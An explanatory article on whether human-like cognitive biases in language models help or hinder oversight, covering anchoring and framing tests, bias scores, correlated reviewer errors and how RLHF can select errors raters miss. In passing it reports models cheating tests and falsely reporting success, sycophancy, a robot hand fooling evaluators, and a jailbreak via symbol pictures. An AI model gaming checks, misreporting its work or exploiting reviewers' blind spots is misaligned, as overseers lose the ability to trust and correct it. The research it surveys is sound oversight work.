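# Human cognitive biases in language models and their effect on oversight

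## Cognitive biases, how they are tested in language models, and what oversight means

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or consistency between equivalent descriptions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and ratings produced by people, and in psychological tests they often make errors that resemble human ones. Someone has to check what these models produce. If the checker is prone to the same errors as the model, the similarity might make checking easier, because she knows what to look for, or harder, because she misses errors she would have made herself. It might also be too weak to matter. This section concerns biases of judgement and social influence, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number or by the questioner's opinion. Prejudice against demographic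 groups is a separate subject.

### Biases and norms

An error must be systematic to count as a bias. A person who always guesses too low when estimating the number of sweets in a jar is biased, while someone whose guesses vary between too high and too low is inaccurate but not biased. The norm in this example is the true count. For many of the best-known biases, there is no correct answer to compare with, so the norm is only that the same question should get the same answer. The evidence of bias is then a pair of inconsistent answers.

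Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number or first item that should not matter. In the classic demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% among those whose number was 10 and 45% among those whose number was 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

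Tversky and Kahneman also found this effect without using a wheel. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in rising order, starting from 1, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from an initial value, here the result of the first few multiplications, and adjust it too little.

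A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Both groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Neither preference is a mistake on its own, but the reversal is, because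 a preference between two options should not depend on how they are worded.

Three more biases come up often in tests of language models:

- Confirmation bias is seeking or weighing evidence so that it favours a belief already held.
- The sunk-cost effect, which researchers also study as escalation of commitment, is the tendency to carry on with a failing project because of the money or effort that has already gone into it.
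- Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common something is once a description is at hand. Tversky and Kahneman told some people that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. For a man whose description fitted both professions equally well, both sets of people put the chance that he was an engineer at 50%, when the right answers were 70% and 30%.

Some researchers dispute these norms. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that framing researchers have used an incomplete idea of equivalence, because two logically equivalent sentences can still tell a listener different things. A doctor who chooses to mention an operation's survival rate rather than its death rate may be hinting at a good opinion of it, and a patient who picks up the hint is not being irrational. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018),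 the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the broader complaint that behavioural economists are themselves biased, and that this has led them to portray psychology as the study of irrationality.

Philosophers also disagree about how bias relates to norms. In his 2022 book *Bias*, Thomas Kelly treats a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, compares this with a "functional" account she has defended, on which a bias is any assumption that guides an inference when the evidence leaves several conclusions open. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above, and usually interprets the scene correctly because of it. In *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, a reviewer objects to Kelly's definition with the example of a basketball referee who always makes the same wrong call against both teams. The referee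 departs from the rules systematically, but he seems incompetent rather than biased.

The definition used here is closest to Kelly's and would count the referee as biased. This matters little here, because an overseer wants to know about any patterned error, whatever it is called. Sher and McKenzie's objection is more serious because it directly concerns how researchers test language models.

### How a language model is made

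Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. It can then continue a document fluently but is not yet a good assistant. Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests and good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Many recent systems are also reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. Users can often ask for more or less of this thinking, which is measured in tokens (roughly, short words or parts of words).

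Human habits of judgement can enter a language model at nearly every stage of training. Pretraining text contains both good and bad human reasoning. People write many of the instruction examples, and RLHF trains the model on people's preferences, so raters who like agreement can end up rewarding sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear. How much each stage contributes has to be measured, since a bias that could enter at a given stage may not have done so.

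### Testing a model for bias

The standard test uses a pair of prompts. The control prompt describes a decision neutrally, and the treatment prompt differs from it only in the biasing element, which is irrelevant to the decision. If the answers differ systematically, that element caused the difference. The method suits automation, which makes large studies practical. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models.

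Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a set of tests that several later researchers have reused. They wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fill in the details for 200 management scenarios. Five variants of each combination gave 30,000 tests. In one anchoring test, the model being tested plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company allocating a budget to promote a new service package. The control prompt ends with a request for an allocation level, with 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt adds a question before that request: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The 87 comes from a separate program rather than the language model.

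This copies the wheel of fortune experiment quite closely, with a comparison first and an estimate second. It also has the advantage that researchers can compare a model with itself, because the first prompt can't affect the answer to the second when the two are sent in separate calls. A person who reads both prompts will probably notice the trick, which is why Tversky and Kahneman used separate groups.

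But nothing in the model's prompt marks 87 as arbitrary, whereas the participants in 1974 watched the wheel spin and could see that the number had nothing to do with the United Nations. An employee whose boss asked "more than 87%?" might reasonably take it as a hint that the figure should be large, and a model trained on human conversation could interpret the question the same way. Some of what researchers score as anchoring could be this kind of inference. Sher and McKenzie made the same point about framing.

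To turn the answers into a single number, Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gives each prompt to the model ten times, since its answers can vary from run to run, and computes a bias score:

s = k × (mean treatment − mean control) / (n − 1)

Each mean is the average option number the model chose under one of the two prompts, and n is the number of answer options. Dividing by n − 1, the largest possible shift, keeps the score between −1 and +1. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the model's answer moves in the same direction as most people's answers under the manipulation (the human direction).

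In an invented example, a high anchor moves a model's mean answer on an 11-point scale from 5.2 to 6.8. High anchors raise people's answers, so k is +1, and s = (6.8 − 5.2) / 10 = 0.16. With the budget options above, where option 1 is 0% and option 11 is 100%, the average allocation rises from 42% to 58%. If a low anchor instead lowered the mean from 5.2 to 3.6, k would be −1 and s would again be 0.16.

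A score of zero means the manipulation made no difference on average. A negative score means it moved the model in the opposite direction from people, which still departs from the norm. Kraishan stresses that the score measures susceptibility to the manipulation, not the quality of either answer. A model could score zero while recommending an absurd budget under both prompts.

Scores from different studies are not always comparable. Malberg and colleagues divide the shift by the larger of the two answers, not by the length of the scale. On a seven-point scale, their method scores a move from option 1 to option 2 as 0.5 and a move from 6 to 7 as 0.14. Kraishan's formula gives 0.17 for both. *CogBias* (2026), another set of tests, reports the shift in percentage points for its judgement tasks.

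Ignoring the sign of bias scores can make random scatter look like a large bias, because positive and negative scores no longer cancel. Malberg and colleagues tested a dummy "model" that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as they should, but its absolute scores averaged 0.54, higher than those of any of the 20 real models. Averaging several answers per prompt before taking the absolute value, as Kraishan does, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

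### What oversight covers

Oversight means checking what an AI system produces, in training or in use, to catch and correct errors. Oversight takes several forms, and a bias harms each in a different way.

Rating answers during training is the form of oversight built into RLHF. The rater usually sees a question and one or more candidate answers, and gives a preference or a score. A mistake affects more than the answer being rated, because training uses the rating as a target, and the model learns mistakes that many raters share.

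Reviewing finished work is more familiar. For example, a programmer reads code that a model wrote, or an editor reads a draft report, before anyone relies on it. The reviewer can run tests or look things up if there is time.

In decision support, a person uses a model's advice but makes the final decision, as a doctor might with a suggested diagnosis. Kraishan points out that the questions in this setting tend to be judgement calls, such as estimates and trade-offs, that no test will settle afterwards. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

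Finally, the overseer may be a model judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's output. Model judges are useful when there is far more output than people could read, but they may not be neutral. Malberg and colleagues decided against using one to validate their tests, citing inconsistencies and biases in such judges, and checked a sample of 300 by hand instead.

### Predicting an error and recognising one

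An overseer needs two abilities that are easy to confuse. The first is predicting where the model will make errors before seeing its output, so that the overseer can decide which tasks to keep from it and which answers to check closely. The second is recognising an error in the output.

An error can be easy to recognise even if nobody could have predicted it. A slip in a long sum may occur anywhere, for example, but anyone with a calculator can spot it. The budget example is the reverse. A manager who knows about anchoring can predict that a prompt containing "87%" will push the recommendation up, but if she sees only the recommendation of 58%, nothing about it looks wrong. She could recognise the error only by comparing that figure with the 42% the model would have given without the anchor, and nobody runs that control prompt outside a laboratory.

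The number of errors a reviewer catches depends on how well she predicts where they are and how well she recognises them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and two reviewers each have time to check 20. The first predicts well and picks 20 answers that contain 8 of the errors, but she recognises only half of those, so she catches 4. The second recognises every error she sees but picks her 20 at random, so she catches 2 on average. If the first reviewer recognised no errors, her predictions would help only if she used them to keep the model off the tasks where she expected errors. When reviewers have to check everything anyway, as raters do with each answer they receive during model training, recognition matters most.

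Human-like biases in a model could affect oversight in two ways. They could help overseers predict the model's errors, since overseers have a lifetime of experience with the human versions. They could also stop overseers from recognising those errors, since the number or wording that misled the model can mislead them too. If both effects occur, the net effect would depend on the form of oversight and on how large each effect is. Both could also be absent, if models resemble people in a few textbook vignettes and make different kinds of errors everywhere else.

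## The view that human-like errors are easier to oversee

People have long experience of each other's mistakes and have built safeguards against them into much of working life. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that language models are hard to supervise more because their mistakes are strange than because they are frequent or serious. If models made ordinary human mistakes, existing safeguards would work on them too.

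### Safeguards designed around human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders write that human errors tend to come at the edge of what someone knows. Errors also cluster, so a student who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and they become more common when the person is tired or distracted. People who are bad at calculus will often say that they don't know the answer. Before looking at any work, a supervisor can therefore guess whom to check, on which topics and at what time of day.

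Institutions design safeguards around these regularities. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders also list copyediting, double-entry bookkeeping and appeals courts.

Several of these safeguards work even if nobody can spot the mistake by looking at it. In double-entry bookkeeping, each transaction goes into two accounts, and a slip in one of them leaves the totals unequal. A nurse who counts eleven clamps where there were twelve doesn't need to know how the surgeon lost one, but the count exists only because somebody knew that surgeons lose clamps. Copyediting and appeals, by contrast, depend on a second person seeing what the first one missed.

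Schneier and Sanders argue that language models lack the regularities that make this possible. A model's errors seem to occur at random, so it might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It also sounds equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who wants help with a business problem can't check only that the model handles profit correctly, because it might still make basic errors about what money is.

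### Training models to make more human mistakes

Schneier and Sanders see two lines of research. One is to invent safeguards for the kinds of errors models make. For example, a user can put the same question to a model many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which no human expert would put up with. The other is to engineer models whose mistakes are more like people's.

They suggest that RLHF could make a model's errors more intelligible if human raters penalised a mistake more heavily the less intelligible it was. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers to a question about tax, one using last year's rate and the other applying the tax to the taxpayer's date of birth. A rater who judges only correctness would fail both. Under the proposal, the second answer would score lower, so when the model can't get the answer right, training would push it towards the kind of error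 an accountant would expect. The essay reports no experiment testing this.

Models may already make some human-like errors. Schneier and Sanders point out that small changes in wording can swing a model's answer, just as they can swing opinion polls. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people perhaps do. Other failures have no human counterpart. For example, one group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words in pictures made of typed symbols.

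### Human biases as a guide to testing

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used the resemblance between human and model errors to look for failures in models that write code. These models can fail in many ways, and the same mistake can appear in programs that look nothing alike, so testers need some idea of what to look for. Jones and Steinhardt took their ideas from psychology.

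They first pick a human bias and alter a prompt in a way that should trigger a similar failure without changing the task. Next, they check whether accuracy falls. Because accuracy could fall for other reasons, they then check whether the wrong answers show signs of that particular failure. They mainly tested OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. Both models are long out of date, and Codex solved only about a third of the 164 standard programming problems they used, even with unaltered prompts.

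Jones and Steinhardt drew on the framing effect to test whether irrelevant material might steer the code Codex wrote. Before the real problem, they put an unrelated function that ended in a line such as one that prints "Hello world!". Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line. On average, the irrelevant line appeared in 81% of its answers, compared with 4.5% for the unaltered prompts. To test anchoring, they supplied a function that began like a correct solution but ended wrongly. In the version with one correct line, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 29.9%, and 61% of the answers contained the loop from the wrong ending.

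Two other experiments used biases that involve mental shortcuts. The availability heuristic means judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Jones and Steinhardt guessed that programmers more often square numbers and then add them than add first and then square, and that Codex would fall back on the familiar order. When they asked for the less familiar order, accuracy dropped from 50% to 17%. Where the switch led to errors, 75% of the outputs had the operations in the familiar order. Attribute substitution means answering an easier question in place of a hard one. To test for it, they asked Codex for a simple function, such as one that adds its inputs, with a misleading name like "product_plus_2". Accuracy fell from 100% to under 5%, and in 52% to 80% of cases the code did what the name implied.

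They then used attribute substitution to look for a harmful failure. They asked Codex for code that would delete only the files that used every software package on a list, guessing that it would replace the "every" condition with a simpler one. With one or two packages on the list, Codex was right on 90% of prompts. With three or more, its code wrongly deleted files on at least 80% of prompts, and it often deleted any file that used even one of the packages.

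The results for GPT-3, a text model, were weaker. Jones and Steinhardt asked it 14 factual questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, after telling it that the answer was above or below some figure. When that figure was off by 50%, GPT-3's estimate moved towards it in 42.9% of cases and away from it in 10.7%, but 32.1% of the answers were gibberish. On the disease problem, GPT-3 answered as people do at the original odds, but at higher odds of success it chose the gamble under both wordings.

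Some of the parallels with psychology are loose. A framing effect requires equivalent descriptions of the same choice, and adding an unrelated function to the top of a prompt does not provide them. Jones and Steinhardt also suggest a cause that has little to do with human judgement. Unfinished functions may often follow one another in public code, so Codex may have continued that pattern. The cause hardly matters to a tester, because the guess still helped find a real fault. But Jones and Steinhardt warn that models may also err in ways that no comparison with people would suggest.

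Researchers still test models this way. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) uses dilemmas from software engineering. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), Shahriar, Cai and colleagues asked eight models to look for security flaws in code. They kept the code fixed and changed only its stated author, the description of the task and the result of an earlier scan. Every model's verdicts shifted. Average susceptibility, which reflects the gap between reassuring and alarming versions, was 33.2% for the description of the task, 23.5% for the earlier scan and 18.4% for the author. Verdicts were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible for flaws that take an understanding of the code to find as for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. A reviewer could therefore recheck "safe" verdicts on code attributed to a senior engineer or accompanied by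 a clean earlier scan. She would have to test her own model first, because some models reacted to authors and earlier scans in the opposite direction.

### What targeted checking gains

A reviewer with limited time can encounter more of a model's errors if she can predict where they will occur. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and she has time to check 200. If she picks at random, she will encounter about 20 errors. But if 60 of the errors fall in a class of 200 outputs that she can identify in advance, such as answers to prompts that mention an irrelevant number, she can check that class and encounter all 60 for the same amount of work. The other 40 errors are among the 800 outputs she doesn't check.

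The gain comes from errors being concentrated, whether or not they are human-like. Later measurements count against Schneier and Sanders's description of model errors as evenly spread. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems, using roughly 100,000 versions of each problem that differed only in names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. The model would calculate 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24, for example, but it rarely failed with other fractions. Kim and colleagues steered their tests towards inputs like these, which let them estimate a failure rate with up to 156 times fewer runs than random sampling. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes similar clusters in code, where three simple text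 filters caught 51.7% of one model's errors in a specialised programming language.

No teacher would have guessed 2/7, which Kim and colleagues found by running the models on every version of the problem and counting the failures. If a model's errors were human-like, a reviewer could skip much of that work because she would already have a fair idea of where to look. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) catalogued the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets, and some of the recurring types do sound like human mistakes, such as leaving out required details and misreading the question.

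### What the argument needs

Targeted checking helps only while the bias stays where the reviewer expects it. If an update to the model left only 10 of the 100 errors in her class of 200, she would do worse than by picking at random. Kraishan cites earlier work in which intuitive biases found in older GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. In Kraishan's own tests of seven models, only anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as in people, so a reviewer who relied on her knowledge of people would often have expected the wrong shift.

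A bias can also disappear when the prompt changes. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models for arbitrary choices and then put the same questions in everyday settings. One model always answered "Monarch" when asked for a random popular butterfly, and it still did so in 93% of the reworded versions. When asked for a random number, the same model answered 42 73% of the time, but only 13% of the time after rewording. Across 4,442 such questions and four models, only about a quarter of the strong preferences persisted after rewording. These preferences are not biases of judgement, but the result is a reason not to trust a pattern seen with a single prompt. The preceding conversation seems to matter less. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), a biased message from the user raised the average size of the bias in six of eight models,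 but only by 0.02 to 0.05, from starting levels of 0.34 to 0.44.

The reviewer also has to know about the bias. Human-likeness should help most here, because people already seem to expect it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume AI will struggle with what humans find difficult. This assumption would help them if a model's errors were human-like, but it misleads them when the errors are not. But people can also learn where a tool fails in other ways. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that calculators are nothing like people, yet everyone knows what to expect of them. Reviewers can also be told where a model does well or badly. In studies with 225 participants, described in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people corrected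 more of a model's failures when they had information on how well it did on different kinds of cases.

Finally, the reviewer must recognise the error when she sees it, and familiar errors may be easier to recognise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about "alien mistakes" in research done by AI agents. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. People can also see their own biases in a machine. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in their own, even when the two sets of decisions were the same, and they were more willing to correct the algorithm's. However, these included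 biases about age, gender and race, which people know to watch for, whereas nothing about an anchored budget figure alerts a reviewer to the bias.

Opponents of the view focus on this last requirement. A human-like error may look right to a human, whereas nobody would accept that cabbages eat goats. A tech worker interviewed for *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) described getting a good, person-like answer and said that "if you're not careful you just run with it". Schneier and Sanders's training proposal could make this worse. Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice, so the training would remove the absurd errors first and leave the plausible ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to have much the same effect.

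How much this matters depends on how many errors the reviewer's own bias makes her miss. In the example of 1,000 outputs, suppose she recognises every error outside the class of 200 but shares the bias that produced the errors inside it. She would have to miss more than five in six of the errors in that class before random checking caught more than checking the class did.

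## The view that shared biases make reviewer and model fail together

A reviewer who shares a model's bias tends to fail on the same cases as the model, and so may miss nearly every error the bias produces. On this view, human-like errors are the worst kind for oversight.

### The rate of uncaught errors

An error gets through review when the model is wrong and the reviewer accepts its answer anyway. The rate of uncaught errors is therefore

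P(uncaught error) = P(model wrong) × P(reviewer accepts | model wrong)

The last term is the probability that the reviewer accepts an answer, given that it is wrong. It depends on how well she does on the cases the model gets wrong, and a reviewer with a good overall record could do badly on those.

The correlation coefficient φ (phi) measures error overlap, the extent to which reviewer and model are wrong on the same cases. If the model is wrong with probability p and the reviewer with probability q, then

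φ = (P(both wrong) − p × q) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The numerator is how often the reviewer and the model are both wrong, minus how often that would happen by chance. φ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases.

Suppose the reviewer and the model are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.4, both fail on 0.04 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 10.4% of cases. The reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but she now misses 52% of the model's errors instead of 20%. A φ of 0.4 is realistic, since Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured 0.41 between people and models in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

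| Outcome | φ = 0 | φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70.4% |
| Only the model wrong (error caught) | 16% | 9.6% |
| Only the reviewer wrong (false alarm) | 16% | 9.6% |
| Both wrong (error uncaught) | 4% | 10.4% |

When their errors overlap, the reviewer and the model agree on 80.8% of cases instead of 68%, but 12.9% of the answers they agree on are wrong, up from 5.9%. A manager who judged the review process by how rarely reviewers objected would think it had improved.

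These figures assume that each question has only one possible wrong answer. On an open question, the reviewer and the model could give different wrong answers, and their disagreement would alert her. A shared bias makes such disagreement less likely, because it pushes both towards the same wrong answer.

Adding reviewers helps little if they all have the bias. Suppose the model makes 20 errors per 100 cases, 8 of them from a bias that every reviewer shares. All the reviewers miss those 8, and each independently misses 20% of the other 12. One reviewer then misses 10.4 errors, as before, two together miss about 8.5, and three miss about 8.1. If each reviewer independently missed 20% of all 20 errors, the figures would be 4, 0.8 and 0.16.

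### Correlated mistakes among raters

Before the current debate, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in their survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that different raters can make the same mistakes. For example, raters asked to pick out text that meets certain constraints may come to prefer evasive or empty answers. When all the raters share such a preference, a majority vote can't correct it the way it can correct one tired rater's mistake.

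The survey also pointed out that training and evaluation failures will be correlated. RLHF rewards what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and developers often judge the result by whether people approve of it. If one panel of raters rewards confident wrong answers, the model will learn to give them, and a second panel will probably rate those answers highly too.

Casper and colleagues recommended using several safety measures whose failures are uncorrelated, but conceded that such measures may be hard to find. One reason, given by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *AI alignment is a human problem*, is that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the training data to auditing the finished system. A bias common to most people could therefore make every measure fail on the same cases.

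### How training on approval selects hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argue that training makes the problem worse. They discuss AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They fear that such agents will produce a convincing but wrong assessment of whether the next generation of AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

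The argument starts from the fact that raters notice some errors and miss others. Training on their approval makes the errors they notice rarer, because those errors lower the model's reward. The errors they miss don't lower it, so training doesn't discourage them. As training goes on, more and more of the remaining errors are ones that raters don't see. The person who later reviews the model's work probably has much the same blind spots as the raters, so she misses these errors too.

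We can calculate the size of the effect using a standard idealisation of RLHF, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In this idealisation, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard training pushes for reward.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, makes an obvious error 20% of the time and makes a subtle error 10% of the time. Raters can't tell the subtle error from a correct answer, so both get a weight of 1, while the obvious error gets 0.1. The weighted shares are 70, 2 and 10, which add up to 82. After training, the model is right 85% of the time and makes the obvious error 2% of the time. But the subtle error has risen from 10% to 12%, because it gains part of the share the obvious error lost.

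Training cuts the model's total error rate from 30% to 15%. But a reviewer with the raters' blind spot misses 83% of the remaining errors, up from a third before training, so slightly more errors go uncaught. If raters preferred the subtle error to the truth and gave it a weight of 2, it would appear in 22% of answers.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that one source of sycophancy may be raters who share a user's misconception and so favour answers that repeat it. They conjecture that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They also prove that, in the idealised case, training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the original model's answers that show it tend to have higher weights. This kind of training can't amplify an error that the original model never makes.

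The calculation leaves out learning that carries over from one task to another. A model that raters have taught to check its arithmetic may also make fewer of the arithmetic mistakes they would have missed. Developers could rely on this by training on tasks that people can check and hoping that the skill extends to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can directly confirm that the skill has extended unless they can judge the harder tasks.

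### Tasks where human judgement is unreliable

The selection argument is much weaker where an objective test sets the reward, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. Bowkis and colleagues apply the argument to what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. People reliably recognise pictures of buses, for example, though nobody can easily write down what makes something a picture of a bus. It is much harder to decide what an experiment on a weak model implies about a far more capable one, and experts may all err in the same direction.

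Whole fields have shared errors of judgement. Most physicists in the 19th century believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, although they had no evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

Physicists corrected the mistake because later work exposed it. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, since they might discover that a safety assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system. In most other work, a shared error does less damage, though it may still go unnoticed.

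Bowkis and colleagues offer no experiment showing that hidden errors build up in this way, and they accept that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Evaluators could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the same method can't count hidden errors on a task whose answer is unknown.

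### Many papers with the same flaw

Reviewers often have to combine many pieces of work, and errors shared across the pieces can mislead them even if they judge each one sensibly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is safe. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%.

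Such correlations can come from the agents, which may be copies of one model. Even different models tend to err together, and Shi and colleagues found a φ of 0.60 between two of them. They can also come from biases that the human reviewers share, or from methods and assumptions common to the whole field. Some correlations are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may appear only in a group of papers, with no visible link between any two.

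The volume of AI work makes this worse. More papers contain more errors in total, and a reviewer with a long queue has less time for each paper. She could ask an agent to pick out the few that matter most, but then she has to trust its judgement.

Reviewers may be less gullible than this suggests. If they know that a set of AI-written papers contains hidden errors, they can give all of the papers less weight, and the main harm would be wasted work rather than false confidence. But to judge how much less weight to give them, reviewers would need some idea of how strongly the errors are correlated.

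### Errors unlike human ones

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make "alien mistakes", like the file name that gives away a test. This is consistent with the idea that reviewer and model share errors, because a reviewer can miss an error for different reasons. She may find it convincing because she would have made it herself, or it may be too strange for her to think of checking. Training on approval leaves both kinds in place because it removes only the errors that raters notice.

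A model can learn to exploit a human weakness that it doesn't share. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. The system learned this behaviour because the evaluators misjudged depth, though it had no such illusion itself.

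The selection argument therefore assumes less than the view it supports. It requires the later reviewer to share the raters' blind spots, but it doesn't require the model to reason like either of them. So if researchers measure φ by having people and models answer the same questions separately, they will find the errors both make but miss the alien ones, which a person would never make yet would still accept from a model.

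### Correcting for a known bias

Those who think human-like errors are easier to oversee can reply that people can correct for a bias they know about. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable". He meant this as a warning that a system which learns perfectly from such ratings will learn the errors too, but if people can describe and predict an error, they might also be able to correct for it.

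The simplest correction is to change what the reviewer sees. In the budget example, she could read a description of the campaign without the 87% and choose her own figure before looking at the model's. She would need to know which detail causes the bias, but not how strong the bias is. This would not work for a misconception she already holds.

She may also do better if she knows what to look for. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI models reviewing the work of AI agents were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what type to look for. Human reviewers might respond differently. Effort alone may not be enough to overcome anchoring, since paying Tversky and Kahneman's participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

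Combining several people's ratings is another option. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* proposes testing whether it helps to pool ratings, give more weight to confident raters, or let raters talk before they decide. Pooling cancels random mistakes but not shared ones, as in the example with three reviewers. Weighting by confidence would help only if people felt less sure where they were biased. Discussion has a better chance if at least one person in the group lacks the bias and can persuade the rest.

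Developers could also correct the reward itself. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It is just large enough to bring the average weight of answers that repeat a user's false belief down to that of answers that correct it. To apply it, developers would need prompts containing user beliefs they know are false, and a reliable way to detect agreement. Agreement is easier to detect than error, but any detector makes mistakes, and a model under training may learn to exploit them. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy the model already had before RLHF.

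Lang and Forré propose something more ambitious, which is to model what the evaluator believes the AI did. In their theory, her rating is a sum over features of the behaviour, each multiplied by how much she values it:

rating = sum of (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

If the developers know she believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat her approval as evidence that she values grasping, and not reward the hand for being in front of the ball. But if she always believes that a grasped ball is also lifted, her ratings can't show which of the two she values. This ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across the cases she sees to separate every combination of features that can occur. An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), proves that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the values inferred from them.

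To build such a model for cognitive biases, researchers would have to measure how people misjudge AI work on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't, or research problems whose solutions appeared after the AI's training data ends. Researchers could count how often reviewers miss each kind of error on these tasks, then apply those rates to tasks where nobody knows the answer. That last step assumes that the biases are the same on both kinds of task.

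Correcting for a bias also does harm if the model never had it. A manager who expects anchoring might cut a recommended budget from 58% to 42%. If the anchor had not affected the model's estimate, her correction would add an error of 16 percentage points.

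## The view that models' errors are their own

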